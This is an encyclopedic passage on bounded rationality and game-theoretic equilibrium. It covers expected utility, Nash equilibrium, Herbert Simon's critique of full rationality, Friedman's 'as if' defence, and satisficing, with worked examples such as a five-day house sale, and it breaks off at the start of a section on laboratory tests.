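# Bounded rationality and equilibrium models: Simon's critique, experimental evidence and the case for heuristics

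## What full rationality and equilibrium assume

Bounded rationality is goal-directed choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing ability. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957. He meant it to replace the decision-maker of standard economics, who knows every option, foresees the consequences of each, ranks all the outcomes and picks the best one without error. Simon called this global rationality, and held that no living organism has the information or computing power for it. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result also depends on what others do, adopted the same decision-maker. Its central concept, the equilibrium that the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, also assumes that each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies.

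### Expected utility

The usual formal version of full rationality, for one person choosing alone, is expected utility theory. It deals in prospects. A prospect is a list of possible consequences x₁, x₂, … xₙ with a probability p₁, p₂, … pₙ for each. If u(x) is a number for how much the person values consequence x (its utility), the value of the whole prospect is the probability-weighted sum

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

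and a fully rational person takes the prospect with the highest V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility is simply money, this bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. With a two-thirds chance of the loss it is worth nothing. Someone who would hate losing €10 more than she would enjoy winning €20 turns down even the first bet, and she is no less rational for it, since the theory takes tastes as given.

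John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person chooses as if she were maximising V if her preferences meet three conditions, even if she never works out any utilities. First, she can compare any two prospects, and her rankings are never circular. Second, if she ranks Q between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q. Third, if she likes P at least as much as Q, mixing the same third prospect into both in the same proportion doesn't change that.

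The theory also assumes that the decision maker sees everything that follows logically from what she already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory, raised this problem in 1967. To comply with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to a paradox, though he could not prove it.

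### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Once a second person enters, the probabilities in the formula are no longer about dice or the weather. They are beliefs about what somebody else will choose. A player's best response is the action that pays her most, given what she believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, the list of actions a* is an equilibrium if

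uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every action aᵢ open to her, where a*₋ᵢ stands for the equilibrium actions of everyone except i. Nobody can gain by changing her own action while the rest stay put.

This definition contains two requirements, which Osborne (2004) sets out in *Nash Equilibrium*: each player chooses rationally given her belief about the others, and every such belief is correct. One of Osborne's examples shows how the first can hold without the second. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If both go to Bach, the Bach lover gets a payoff of 2 and the Stravinsky lover gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both go to Stravinsky, and each gets 0 if they go separately. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium. Now suppose that each expects the other to give in. Each goes to the concert they prefer and sits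 alone. Each action was the best one given the belief behind it, but the beliefs were wrong, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player's best choice does not depend on beliefs about what the other player will do. Two suspects in separate cells can each stay quiet or inform on the other, and informing gives each of them a shorter sentence whatever the other does. If people in an experiment nevertheless stay quiet, Osborne points out, mistaken beliefs cannot be the reason. Either they failed to choose what was best for them, or they cared about something besides their own payoff.

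### Deleting dominated strategies

Sometimes players can work out what to believe about each other from the payoffs alone. In the game below, Row picks U or D and, at the same time, Column picks L, M or R. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. For Column, M strictly dominates R because it yields 2 rather than 1 against U, and 1 rather than 0 against D, so we can eliminate R. Row then gets 1 from U in both remaining columns and 0 from D, so we can eliminate D. Column now faces only U, against which L yields 0 and M yields 2, so we can eliminate L. That leaves (U, M), the game's only equilibrium.

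The arithmetic is trivial, but each step asks more of the players' beliefs than the step before:

- To drop R, Column needs only to look at his own payoffs. He need believe nothing about Row.
- To drop D, Row must know Column's payoffs and believe that he is rational enough to avoid R.
- To drop L, Column must believe that Row is rational, and also that Row believes him to be rational.

The players don't have to be certain of these beliefs. If Row thinks Column will play R with probability r, U is worth 1 − r to her and D is worth 2r, so she should switch to D once r is above one third. Column should switch to L once he thinks D is more likely than not. Players who moderately suspect that the other is confused will therefore still play (U, M), but a strong suspicion will lead them away from it, even if both are in fact fully rational.

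Carried on for as many rounds as a game allows, the procedure captures exactly what follows from common belief in rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls this the fundamental theorem of its subject. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce reached a closely related idea independently in 1984. They called a strategy rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that itself credits them with rationality, at every level. In two-player games the rationalisable strategies are precisely those that survive repeated deletion. (With three or more players it matters whether a player may think that the others' choices are correlated.)

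In many games, though, deletion never gets started. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, gives this one:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 7, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Middle** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 7 | 0, 5 | 7, 0 |

The only equilibrium is (Middle, Centre), but no strategy is dominated and every strategy is rationalisable. Row can play Top because she expects Left. She can expect Left because she thinks Column expects Bottom. Column can expect Bottom if he thinks Row expects Right, and she can expect Right if she thinks he expects Top, which completes the loop. Crawford calls this a helix of beliefs. Nobody makes an error of choice at any point in it, and it can support any combination of actions in the table. As Crawford says, many of the beliefs are psychologically far-fetched, but rationality alone does not exclude them.

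Neither individual rationality nor common knowledge of rationality implies equilibrium, and equilibrium does not require common knowledge of rationality. Two players are in equilibrium if both are rational and each is right about what the other will do, whatever they think of each other's reasoning ability. With more players, the known sufficient conditions are stricter and usually include that all the players formed their beliefs from a shared starting point.

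### Mixed strategies

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player simply picks an action. One example is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Row picks Top or Bottom and Column picks Left or Right. If the outcome is (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right), Row gets 80 and Column gets 40. Otherwise Row gets 40 and Column gets 80. In every outcome, the player who got 40 would have got 80 by choosing the other action, so no pair of actions is an equilibrium.

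Nash let players use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action, and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions then has at least one equilibrium. To find the equilibrium here, let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row then expects 80q + 40(1 − q) from Top and 40q + 80(1 − q) from Bottom. If Top is worth more, Row always plays Top and Column's best response is always to play Right, but Row would then do better with Bottom. A similar contradiction follows if Bottom is worth more. The two must therefore be worth the same to Row, which gives q = ½. By the same argument, Row must play Top half the time. Both players then expect a payoff of 60.

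The indifference condition oddly makes Column's probabilities depend on Row's payoffs rather than his own. Suppose Row's payoff at (Top, Left) doubles to 160 and nothing else changes. Row's indifference now requires 160q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q), so q falls to ¼. Row's mix stays at half and half because it is determined by Column's payoffs, which haven't changed. If Row played Top more often because of its higher payoff, that would be a departure from equilibrium.

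Row also has no clear reason to keep to half and half, since every mix gives her the same expected payoff of 60 against Column's mix. Partly for this reason, many theorists now interpret a player's probabilities as the other player's uncertainty about what she will do, or as the proportions in which a large population of players uses each action, rather than as deliberate coin-tossing.

### Backward induction

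Backward induction is another method, for games in which players move in turn. It starts by working out what the player making the last move would do, then works back to the first move. In the concert game, the Bach lover might buy a ticket first, and the Stravinsky lover might see which concert it is for before buying the second. Choosing the same concert gives the second player 1 if the first ticket is for Bach and 2 if it is for Stravinsky, while choosing the other concert gives 0. The second player will therefore follow the first in either case, so the first player picks Bach, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

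The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the Stravinsky lover's strategy is to hear Stravinsky no matter what. The Bach lover's best response is to give in and take 1 rather than 0, and as long as the Bach lover gives in, the Stravinsky lover loses nothing by this strategy. Eric van Damme uses a similar game in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, to show that such an equilibrium is flawed because it rests on a threat that the second player would not want to carry out. If the Bach lover has already bought a Bach ticket, the Stravinsky lover who insists on Stravinsky spends the evening alone. Reinhard Selten's remedy was to require an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from any point onwards. Backward induction finds the equilibria that pass this test, which Selten called subgame perfect.

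In a two-move game, the first player needs only to know the second player's payoffs and trust him to act on them. Now suppose a longer game in which Ann can stop or pass to Bob, Bob can stop or pass back, and Ann then makes the final choice, with payoffs such that Ann should stop at once according to backward induction. If she passes, Bob has seen a move that the method rules out. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that Bob cannot then keep believing that everyone's rationality is common knowledge, which was the basis for the calculation. Robert Aumann nevertheless proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward induction outcome, while Robert Stalnaker built models in which it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how players respond to surprises. Backward induction works if they treat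 every position as a fresh start and expect rational play from there on, an assumption that is tolerable after one unexpected move but looks stubborn after several.

### Two reasons to expect equilibrium

Rationality does not guarantee correct beliefs, so something else must explain them. Nash proposed two explanations in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and these are still the usual ones.

In one of them, the players reason their way to equilibrium. They play the game once, know its full structure, and try to predict how it will go if everyone is rational. Nash assumed that there is only one such prediction, that the players can deduce it, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to act against it. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition. Uniqueness fails in the concert game, which has two equilibria in which nobody mixes, and the players cannot use the argument to choose between them.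 Even where the equilibrium is unique, as in Crawford's table, they reach it only if each trusts the others to follow equilibrium logic too, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Nash called this reading "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

The other account, which Nash called mass action, relies on experience. Each role in the game has a large population of people, and new groups of players keep forming at random. The players need not have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only notice which actions have had high payoffs, and use those. If the share of people using each action is steady, and everyone has learned which actions have the highest payoff, then every action still in use is a best response to the rest, which is the definition of equilibrium. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this passage appears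 in none of Nash's publications, and few people knew of it until shortly before 1994. This account is much less demanding than the other, but Nash assumed the steady shares and did not derive them. He therefore showed that play is at an equilibrium if it settles, but not that it will settle. There is a large experimental and mathematical literature on whether it does.

The learning account is also limited to cases where people play the same game, or very similar ones, many times against changing opponents, and Crawford thinks that few of the situations economists study have precedents that close. When people first meet a game, only the reasoning account can justify assuming equilibrium. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, doubt that it can do so except in simple games, because the reasoning is intricate and even people who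 can follow it may doubt that others will. People sometimes need reminding to consider what another person knows at all, and they give the example of signs on the backs of trucks warning drivers that if they can't see the mirrors, the trucker can't see them.

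## Simon's argument against the fully rational decision-maker

Crawford and colleagues doubt that people can reason their way to equilibrium when they have to think about each other. Simon's doubts began with an easier task. In 1934 and 1935 he studied how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, yet they argued continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervisors. The textbook solution was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) explained that the officials couldn't do this because nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved in either use. The two men also pictured playgrounds differently,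 one as a green space in a grey city and the other as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

Economists had criticized the psychology of "economic man" long before Simon. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace this criticism to historical economists in Germany and Britain and institutional economists in the United States, some of them writing in the nineteenth century. Simon's contribution was to state exactly what the standard theory requires of a person and to sketch a formal theory that requires less.

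### What the classical rules demand

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) begins with three rules from the decision theory of the time. Each rule starts from a set of options, the possible outcomes of each option, and a payoff for every outcome.

- **Max-min:** find the worst payoff each option could bring, and take the option whose worst payoff is highest.
- **Expected value:** take the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of payoffs, as in expected utility theory.
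- **Certainty:** if each option has one known outcome, take the option with the best outcome.

Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that pays 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, or another that pays 4 in any weather. Max-min selects the safe crop. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the expected value rule selects the risky crop, since its expected payoff is 5. The certainty rule also selects the risky crop if the farmer knows that the year will be wet. The three rules differ in how much the farmer has to know about the weather, but he needs a good deal of other knowledge to use any of them.

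The farmer must be able to specify every possible outcome of each choice and rank all the outcomes on a single scale. Simon points out that someone comparing two jobs may have no common measure for salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Under the expected value rule, the farmer also needs a definite probability for every outcome. The rules also treat the list of options as fixed, which people resist. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds, they were extremely reluctant to keep to the options on offer and tried to invent safer ones.

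Simon then made his main empirical claim, that there is "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity. This is weaker than proof that they don't. He conceded that the unconscious mind might be a better decision-maker than the conscious one, and that his own picture of how people choose came from casual observation. He concluded only that the real process might be quite different from the rules, and that it was worth trying to describe.

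### Computing limits as part of the problem

In any theory of the best choice, the theorist holds some things fixed and works out what is best given them. These are usually in the outside world, such as prices or the weather. But an animal's top speed also limits what it can do, and we don't call the animal irrational for failing to run faster. Simon argued that limits on calculation should be treated the same way, and that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

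Chess illustrates this well because the players have complete information and are limited only by their ability to calculate. Every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly, and backward induction would in principle show which. Simon took two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could go in about 10²⁴ legal ways, or roughly 32 possibilities per move. A player who checked one sequence every second would need about two million times the age of the universe. Simon needed fewer than 100 lines of play because he followed only promising moves and stopped when he reached a clearly won position. He was looking for a good move rather than the best one, an approach he later called satisficing.

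The figures are rough and come from one man's trial on two positions, but later research supports the smaller one. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) reports studies by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and by Simon's own laboratory in which expert players seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving. As Simon pointed out in 1955, the shortcut also depends on many winning positions in chess being recognisable as such. In a game where winning and losing positions looked alike, a player could not stop early and would again face something like the full 10²⁴.

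### How people choose and how they should choose

Simon's 1955 paper makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is descriptive, that people do not choose by the classical rules. The second is about what counts as a good choice. Simon argues that how a person should act given her limits is a separate question from how she would act if she had greater abilities, judged "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". Telling a chess player to work through 10²⁴ variations does not help her, even though doing so would find the best move.

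Simon wrote that the shortcuts people use may not be the best available, even among those simple enough for them to carry out, so what people do is not necessarily sensible. A chess player who examines 80 lines might do better by examining a different 80. Describing her habits therefore cannot show what she ought to do, though Simon expected advisers to learn a lot from such a description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of theory, using arithmetic as an example. A descriptive theory covers how people actually add and multiply. A normative theory supplies the standard for a correct answer, which in arithmetic comes from a set of axioms. A prescriptive theory sets out how people can do better by that standard, given their abilities, so a good course for children differs from one for adults even though 7 × 8 is 56 for both. In these terms, Simon's advice was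 mostly prescriptive. According to the encyclopedia, he kept expected utility as the normative standard in his early writings. He objected to using that standard as a description of people or as a set of instructions for them.

### Substantive and procedural rationality

In 1976 Simon named the two ways of judging a choice. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the person's goals, given the conditions she faces, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

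Finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements shows the difference between substantive and procedural rationality. The prices, the contents of each food and the requirements determine the substantively rational diet, so we need to know nothing about the shopper except her goal. Simon thought economists had been able to ignore psychology because, if people always find the best solution, a description of the problem is enough to predict what they will do. Procedural rationality concerns how the shopper looks for the diet, and whether her method is a good one given her time and computing power.

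The distinction hardly matters when the problem is easy. Someone offered either a quarter or a dime will take the quarter, and we learn nothing from her choice about how she thinks. The distinction does matter for a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. He could in principle find it by measuring every possible route, but with 30 cities there are more than 10³⁰ of them. Simon concluded that a useful theory of rationality for such problems is a theory of efficient methods for finding good solutions.

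He had worked on a business problem of this kind with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A factory whose orders go up and down can keep production steady by holding stock, but stock costs money, and each month's decision affects all the later ones. In general, calculating the best plan took far too much work. The four assumed that costs rise with the square of the deviation from a target, which makes the best plan a simple formula. The formula needs only the average forecast of future sales, not the full range of possibilities. Nobody believed that real costs had exactly this shape, but the team hoped that the best plan under this assumption would be good enough for a real factory.

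### Games and oligopoly

Simon thought substantive rationality failed altogether in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. The French economist Augustin Cournot had shown in the nineteenth century that a firm's most profitable output depends on what the others produce. Simon called this problem "the permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory".

A market with two firms illustrates Simon's objection. The firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Cournot assumed that each firm takes the other's output as fixed. If a firm expects its rival to produce 40, its own profit from producing q is q(80 − q), which is highest at q = 40. When both produce 40, the price is also 40 and each earns 1,600. Suppose instead that one firm expects its rival to adjust. The rival's best response to q is (120 − q)/2, so the first firm's profit is q(120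 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 60. If the rival does adjust and produces 30, the first firm earns 1,800 and the rival 900. But if both firms produce 60, each hoping the other will adjust, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. To choose between 40 and 60, a profit-maximising firm therefore needs an assumption about how its rival decides, and Simon regarded all the competing theories of oligopoly as assumptions of that sort.

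Economists had hoped that game theory would settle what counts as rational when each side is trying to outguess the other. In his Nobel lecture, Simon judged that it had instead proved the difficulty permanent, because an unambiguous criterion of rationality is "virtually impossible" to define in such situations. If someone rejects the criterion that everyone else accepts for a particular game, we cannot show by logic that he is wrong.

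Simon's complaint goes too far as a statement about all games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, informing is best whatever the other player does. A game theorist would add that firms choosing at the same time are playing a different game from firms choosing in turn. The equilibrium outputs are 40 each in the first game and 60 and 30 in the second. In the simultaneous game with two firms, repeatedly deleting dominated outputs leads to 40 each, although this takes infinitely many rounds. With three firms, the deletion stops after one round and leaves every output from 0 to 60 open. Simon's complaint is therefore sound for a large class of games, including the concert game with its two equilibria.

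In 1961 Muth offered a way around the problem by proposing that firms' forecasts are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. This hypothesis, called rational expectations, assumes that beliefs about prices are right, just as Nash equilibrium assumes that beliefs about strategies are right, and neither explains how people came to hold those beliefs. Muth got the idea from the factory project. Simon noted the irony that what some of the team had seen as a convenient simplification became, for Muth, a main defence of perfect rationality.

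### Friedman's "as if" defence

The economist Milton Friedman published the best-known defence of maximising models in 1953. He agreed that businesspeople do not solve the equations in economics textbooks, but argued that this didn't matter because a theory should be judged by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict. He did not consider the realism of its assumptions a separate test.

One of Friedman's examples was the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a dropped object falls ½gt² in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is also very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, so the ball behaves as if there were no air. Another example was an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of the angles and calculates instantly. He doesn't do these calculations, but he would not be an expert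 unless he could somehow get the same results. Friedman thought that firms, too, act as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable output. His reason was that firms with profitable habits grow, however they came by them, while firms with unprofitable habits lose money and eventually close.

Friedman's reply is a good answer to the 1955 argument taken alone. If economists never claimed that people perform the computations, a lack of evidence that they do doesn't count against the theory. The reply also answers some of the evidence from business. R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch reported in 1939 that firms often set prices by adding a fixed percentage to their costs. On Friedman's view, a firm's account of its pricing is about as weak a test of the theory as the billiard player's account of his shots.

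### Simon's reply

In his Nobel lecture, Simon accepted that economists had never claimed people do the calculations in expected utility theory. He argued that people do not even behave as if they had done them. The theory makes predictions about individual choices as well as whole markets, and Simon pointed out that researchers can check the predictions about individuals directly.

Simon cited an experiment in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence and are rewarded for each correct guess. In the sequence, 70 per cent of the symbols are X and the rest are O, so someone who always says X will be right 70 per cent of the time. Almost everyone instead looks for patterns and ends up guessing X about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation,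 a research institute. He also cited field research in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found equally large departures from the theory in people's decisions about whether to buy flood insurance.

Simon argued next that successful predictions about whole markets do not show that people maximise. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, as the standard theory predicts, but Gary Becker, a defender of the theory, showed in 1962 that many other rules produce the same result. If shoppers with $100 each buy a random quantity of apples that they can afford, then at $1 an apple they buy between 0 and 100, and 50 on average. At $2 they can afford at most 50, and the average falls to 25. Demand falls as the price rises, although nobody is maximising. In other cases Simon thought the standard theory did worse than its rivals. It requires a firm's average costs to rise once the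 firm grows beyond a certain size, but in many industries the data showed costs staying level or still falling among the largest firms.

He also used the example of the falling ball as a counterargument. The vacuum formula works for the ball because air hardly affects it, so the assumption is nearly true in that case, but nobody would use the formula for a heavy object sinking in molasses.

Friedman had anticipated part of this. He used a feather to show where the formula breaks down, and held that a theory is incomplete until it specifies the circumstances in which it works. He could set aside the guessing experiment as outside the range of what economists want to explain. But he would then need to specify where that range ends, and past successes are a poor guide to whether a new case falls within it. Physicists know that a feather will fall slowly because they understand air resistance.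 Economists would similarly need to understand how people decide, which is what Simon wanted to study.

In Friedman's own examples, the billiard player has taken thousands of shots and seen at once how each turned out, and competition has weeded out the worst firms. These examples suggest that we can reasonably expect results close to the best where people have that kind of practice or where those who do badly disappear, much as in Nash's mass-action account of equilibrium. The same expectation may not hold for a person who buys flood insurance once or plays a game for the first time, because that person has had neither the practice nor the selection.

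Simon's case has weak points too. If downward-sloping demand fits almost any decision rule, it is no evidence for his own theory either, and he admitted that showing that no market data require maximisation would take a much longer review. Theories of bounded rationality are also harder to use, because predicting what people will do requires knowing the procedure they follow as well as their situation. He accepted that the standard theory might work well enough in stable markets close to competitive equilibrium. He thought the case for replacing it became strong under uncertainty and in markets with a few large firms.

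Robert Aumann, the game theorist whose work on backward induction came up earlier, saw the same tension in the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. Daniel Kahneman received half of it for research showing that people rely on rules of thumb, and Vernon Smith received the other half for laboratory experiments, including some on markets. In *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, Aumann summed up the prize by saying that Kahneman had shown people to be irrational and Smith had shown them to be rational. Distinguishing rational rules from rational acts offers a way to reconcile these findings. A rule can serve people well in the situations they usually meet even though some of the acts it leads to are mistakes. If experience and competition select rules rather than single acts, we should expect good results in familiar settings and errors in unusual ones, such as a psychologist's puzzle.

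### Objections to the premises, the predictions and the advice

Aumann's *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1997) collected five arguments against models of full rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates. They fall into three groups, and the "as if" defence works against only some of them.

Three of the objections are to the premises. The first is that most people, even in quite simple decisions, do not look through all their options and deliberately pick the best. The second is that they would usually find this too difficult if they tried. Simon made both arguments in 1955, and Friedman's defence answers both because it does not depend on how people reach their decisions. The third is that people in experiments violate the basic assumptions of decision theory, such as the assumption that preferences never run in a circle. This is harder to dismiss because those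 assumptions are about what people choose, so someone who violates them is not behaving as if she were maximising expected utility. Friedman could still reply that the violations are too small or too rare to affect a market, but that is a factual claim that needs evidence in each case.

Aumann objects to the predictions of rational analysis because observed behaviour often differs from them. This objection applies Friedman's own test, and Friedman has no defence against it if the predictions fail in situations that economists want to explain.

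The last argument is that some of the theory's conclusions look unreasonable as advice. Savage's bet on a digit of π is an example. Good predictions cannot answer this objection and experiments cannot establish it, because both concern only how people behave, and a theory might describe everyone's behaviour perfectly and still recommend something foolish. Most of those who accept the objection have tried to repair the theory, often by including the time and effort of thinking in what a rational person weighs when she maximises. Simon doubted that this would help, since a person who cannot work out the best choice is unlikely to know how much time and effort finding it would take.

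## Satisficing: how the procedure works

A person who cannot find the best option, or calculate how long to look for it, still needs a way to decide when to stop. Simon proposed satisficing, in which she searches through the options and takes the first that meets her aspiration level. That level is the lowest payoff she considers satisfactory, and she adjusts it with experience.

### The steps

In his 1955 paper, Simon reduced payoffs to two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. If someone selling a house has an aspiration level of $15,000, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both count as 1. In general, the person choosing does the following:

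1. She picks out some outcomes that would satisfy her.
2. She finds an option that might lead to them, and investigates what else it could lead to.
3. If all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, she takes it and stops. Otherwise she moves on to another option.
4. If satisfactory options prove easy to find, she raises her aspiration level. If they prove hard to find, she lowers it.

A satisficer never has to rank the outcomes, compare options or investigate options she doesn't reach. She also doesn't need to estimate what further search would require, because once an option scores 1, meaning satisfactory, no other option can score higher.

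Simon gave two reasons why a seller might rate offers for her house only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, even though any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Offers often come one at a time, and she has to answer each before she sees the next. Also, if extra money means little to her above a certain price, the two ratings are a fair approximation to her real preferences. Neither reason applies when two offers arrive together and she cares about the difference. In that case Simon's seller takes the higher offer, so she does compare options when comparing is easy.

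The test in step 3 is strict because every possible payoff must reach the aspiration level. With an aspiration level of 3, the farmer from the earlier example rejects the risky crop, which pays nothing in a dry year, and plants the safe one, which always pays 4. A 1953 draft of Simon's paper included looser tests, in which an option passes if its expected payoff reaches the aspiration level, or if the chance of falling short is small enough. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the risky crop has an expected payoff of 5 and passes the first of these. Unlike the strict test, both looser tests require the farmer to know the probabilities.

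If the farmer's aspiration level is 6, neither crop passes the strict test and the procedure has no solution. He can look for a third crop or lower the level. Lowering it will eventually work if he can return to rejected options, because the level will at some point fall to the worst outcome of one of them. The safe crop passes once the level reaches 4. If he lowers the level in very small steps and rechecks every option each time, he ends up with the max-min choice, but only after at least as much work as finding it directly. Satisficing therefore saves effort only if he finds an acceptable option fairly early.

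Rising aspirations help with the opposite problem, too many satisfactory options. The choice then depends on which one the person examines first, and Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which a chess player looks at moves. A higher aspiration level leaves fewer satisfactory options, so the order matters less. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case Based Optimization* gives another reason for adjusting in both directions. It treats the aspiration level as what a person can reasonably hope for, which must take account of how well things have gone so far.

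### Several goals at once

When goals have no common measure, such as the salary and climate of a job, Simon proposed giving each goal its own aspiration level and accepting only an option that meets them all. If Vᵢ is the payoff on goal i and kᵢ is the aspiration level for that goal, an option is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. A job seeker might insist on at least $60,000 and a commute of at most 40 minutes. She never has to decide how much money a minute of commuting is worth, but she turns down a job at $120,000 with a 45-minute commute, which she might regret. The rule also does not rank two jobs that both pass.

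The same rule works for a group if each level belongs to a different member. For example, the two Milwaukee officials could have looked for a playground budget acceptable to both without agreeing on what playgrounds were for.

Reinhard Selten developed this idea into aspiration adaptation theory, first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. In a lecture, he named search for alternatives, satisficing and aspiration adaptation as the principles of bounded rationality. *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) illustrates the theory with a company that wants to be as profitable as possible but can't work out how profit depends on everything it does. Its manager instead chooses a few goals she can observe, such as a high price and good quality, ranks them by urgency and sets an aspiration level for each.

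In each period the manager takes one action from a short list, such as raising the price by 5 per cent, or cutting it by 10 per cent while spending 15 per cent more on marketing. If she can meet all her current aspirations at once, she tries to raise the most urgent one, then the next most urgent if that is impossible. If she can't meet them all, she lowers one of them, chosen according to her priorities. For instance, if customers won't pay the price she hoped for, she might settle for a lower one. She never has to specify how much quality she would give up for a higher price.

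Rosenfeld and Kraus asked nearly 70 people how they would solve two fairly simple optimisation problems, and nearly 100 others to write programs to solve them. They also studied more than 100 negotiations between people over five or six issues. The overwhelming majority of people and programs used key elements of the theory, even where optimal methods were available. This is good evidence that people often deal with one goal at a time and settle for good-enough values, but weaker evidence for the theory's full set of rules. Selten himself thought the theory would probably need extensive experiments and some modification before it fitted behaviour.

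### Selling a house in five days

A small version of Simon's house sale shows how much a satisficer can lose. A seller receives one offer a day for five days, and each is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. She can't go back to an offer she has refused, and she must sell by the fifth day.

The optimal seller uses backward induction. On the last day she accepts anything, and expects 50. On any earlier day she should accept an offer if it is higher than what she expects to get by waiting. Let vₙ be her expected price when n days remain, so that v₁ = 50. Today's offer beats waiting with probability (100 − vₙ₋₁)/100, and offers that do so average (100 + vₙ₋₁)/2. Otherwise she waits, and expects vₙ₋₁. Therefore

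vₙ = (100 − vₙ₋₁)/100 × (100 + vₙ₋₁)/2 + vₙ₋₁/100 × vₙ₋₁ = 50 + vₙ₋₁²/200

which gives these figures:

| Day | Lowest offer to accept | Expected price if the house is still unsold that morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 74.2 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose a satisficer holds out for 70 until the last day and then accepts any offer. She reaches the last day with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Her expected price is 0.76 × 85 + 0.24 × 50, or about 76.6, which is less than 1 below the optimum. If she holds out for 90 instead, she reaches the last day about 66 per cent of the time and her expected price is only 65.5.

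The aspiration level doesn't have to be exact. The best fixed level is about 67, which yields 76.7, and any level between 50 and 80 yields more than 73. Lowering the level each day also recovers most of what a seller loses by starting too high. A seller who asks for 90 on the first day, then 80, 70 and 60, and accepts anything on the fifth day can expect about 75.3.

To calculate her acceptance prices, the optimal seller must know how many days remain and the probability of every possible offer on each of them. Simon called this "virtually complete information" about future offers. Once the satisficer has an aspiration level, she needs to know only whether today's offer meets it and whether this is the last day.

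The comparison slightly overstates how well the satisficing seller does, though, because whoever picked 70 rather than 90 already knew something about the market. If offers ran only from 0 to 60, a seller holding out for 70 would always wait until the last day and get 30 on average, while the optimal seller would get 46.5. Simon's own seller avoids this by starting with a high price and adjusting it in response to offers, without calculating probabilities.

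### Testing satisficing in the laboratory

Satisficing is hard to test from final choices alone. If we don't know the order in which someone looked at the options, we can explain any choice by supposing that they found every option satisfactory and took the first one they saw. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) solved this problem in *Search and Satisficing* by recording how people's choices changed while they were still looking.

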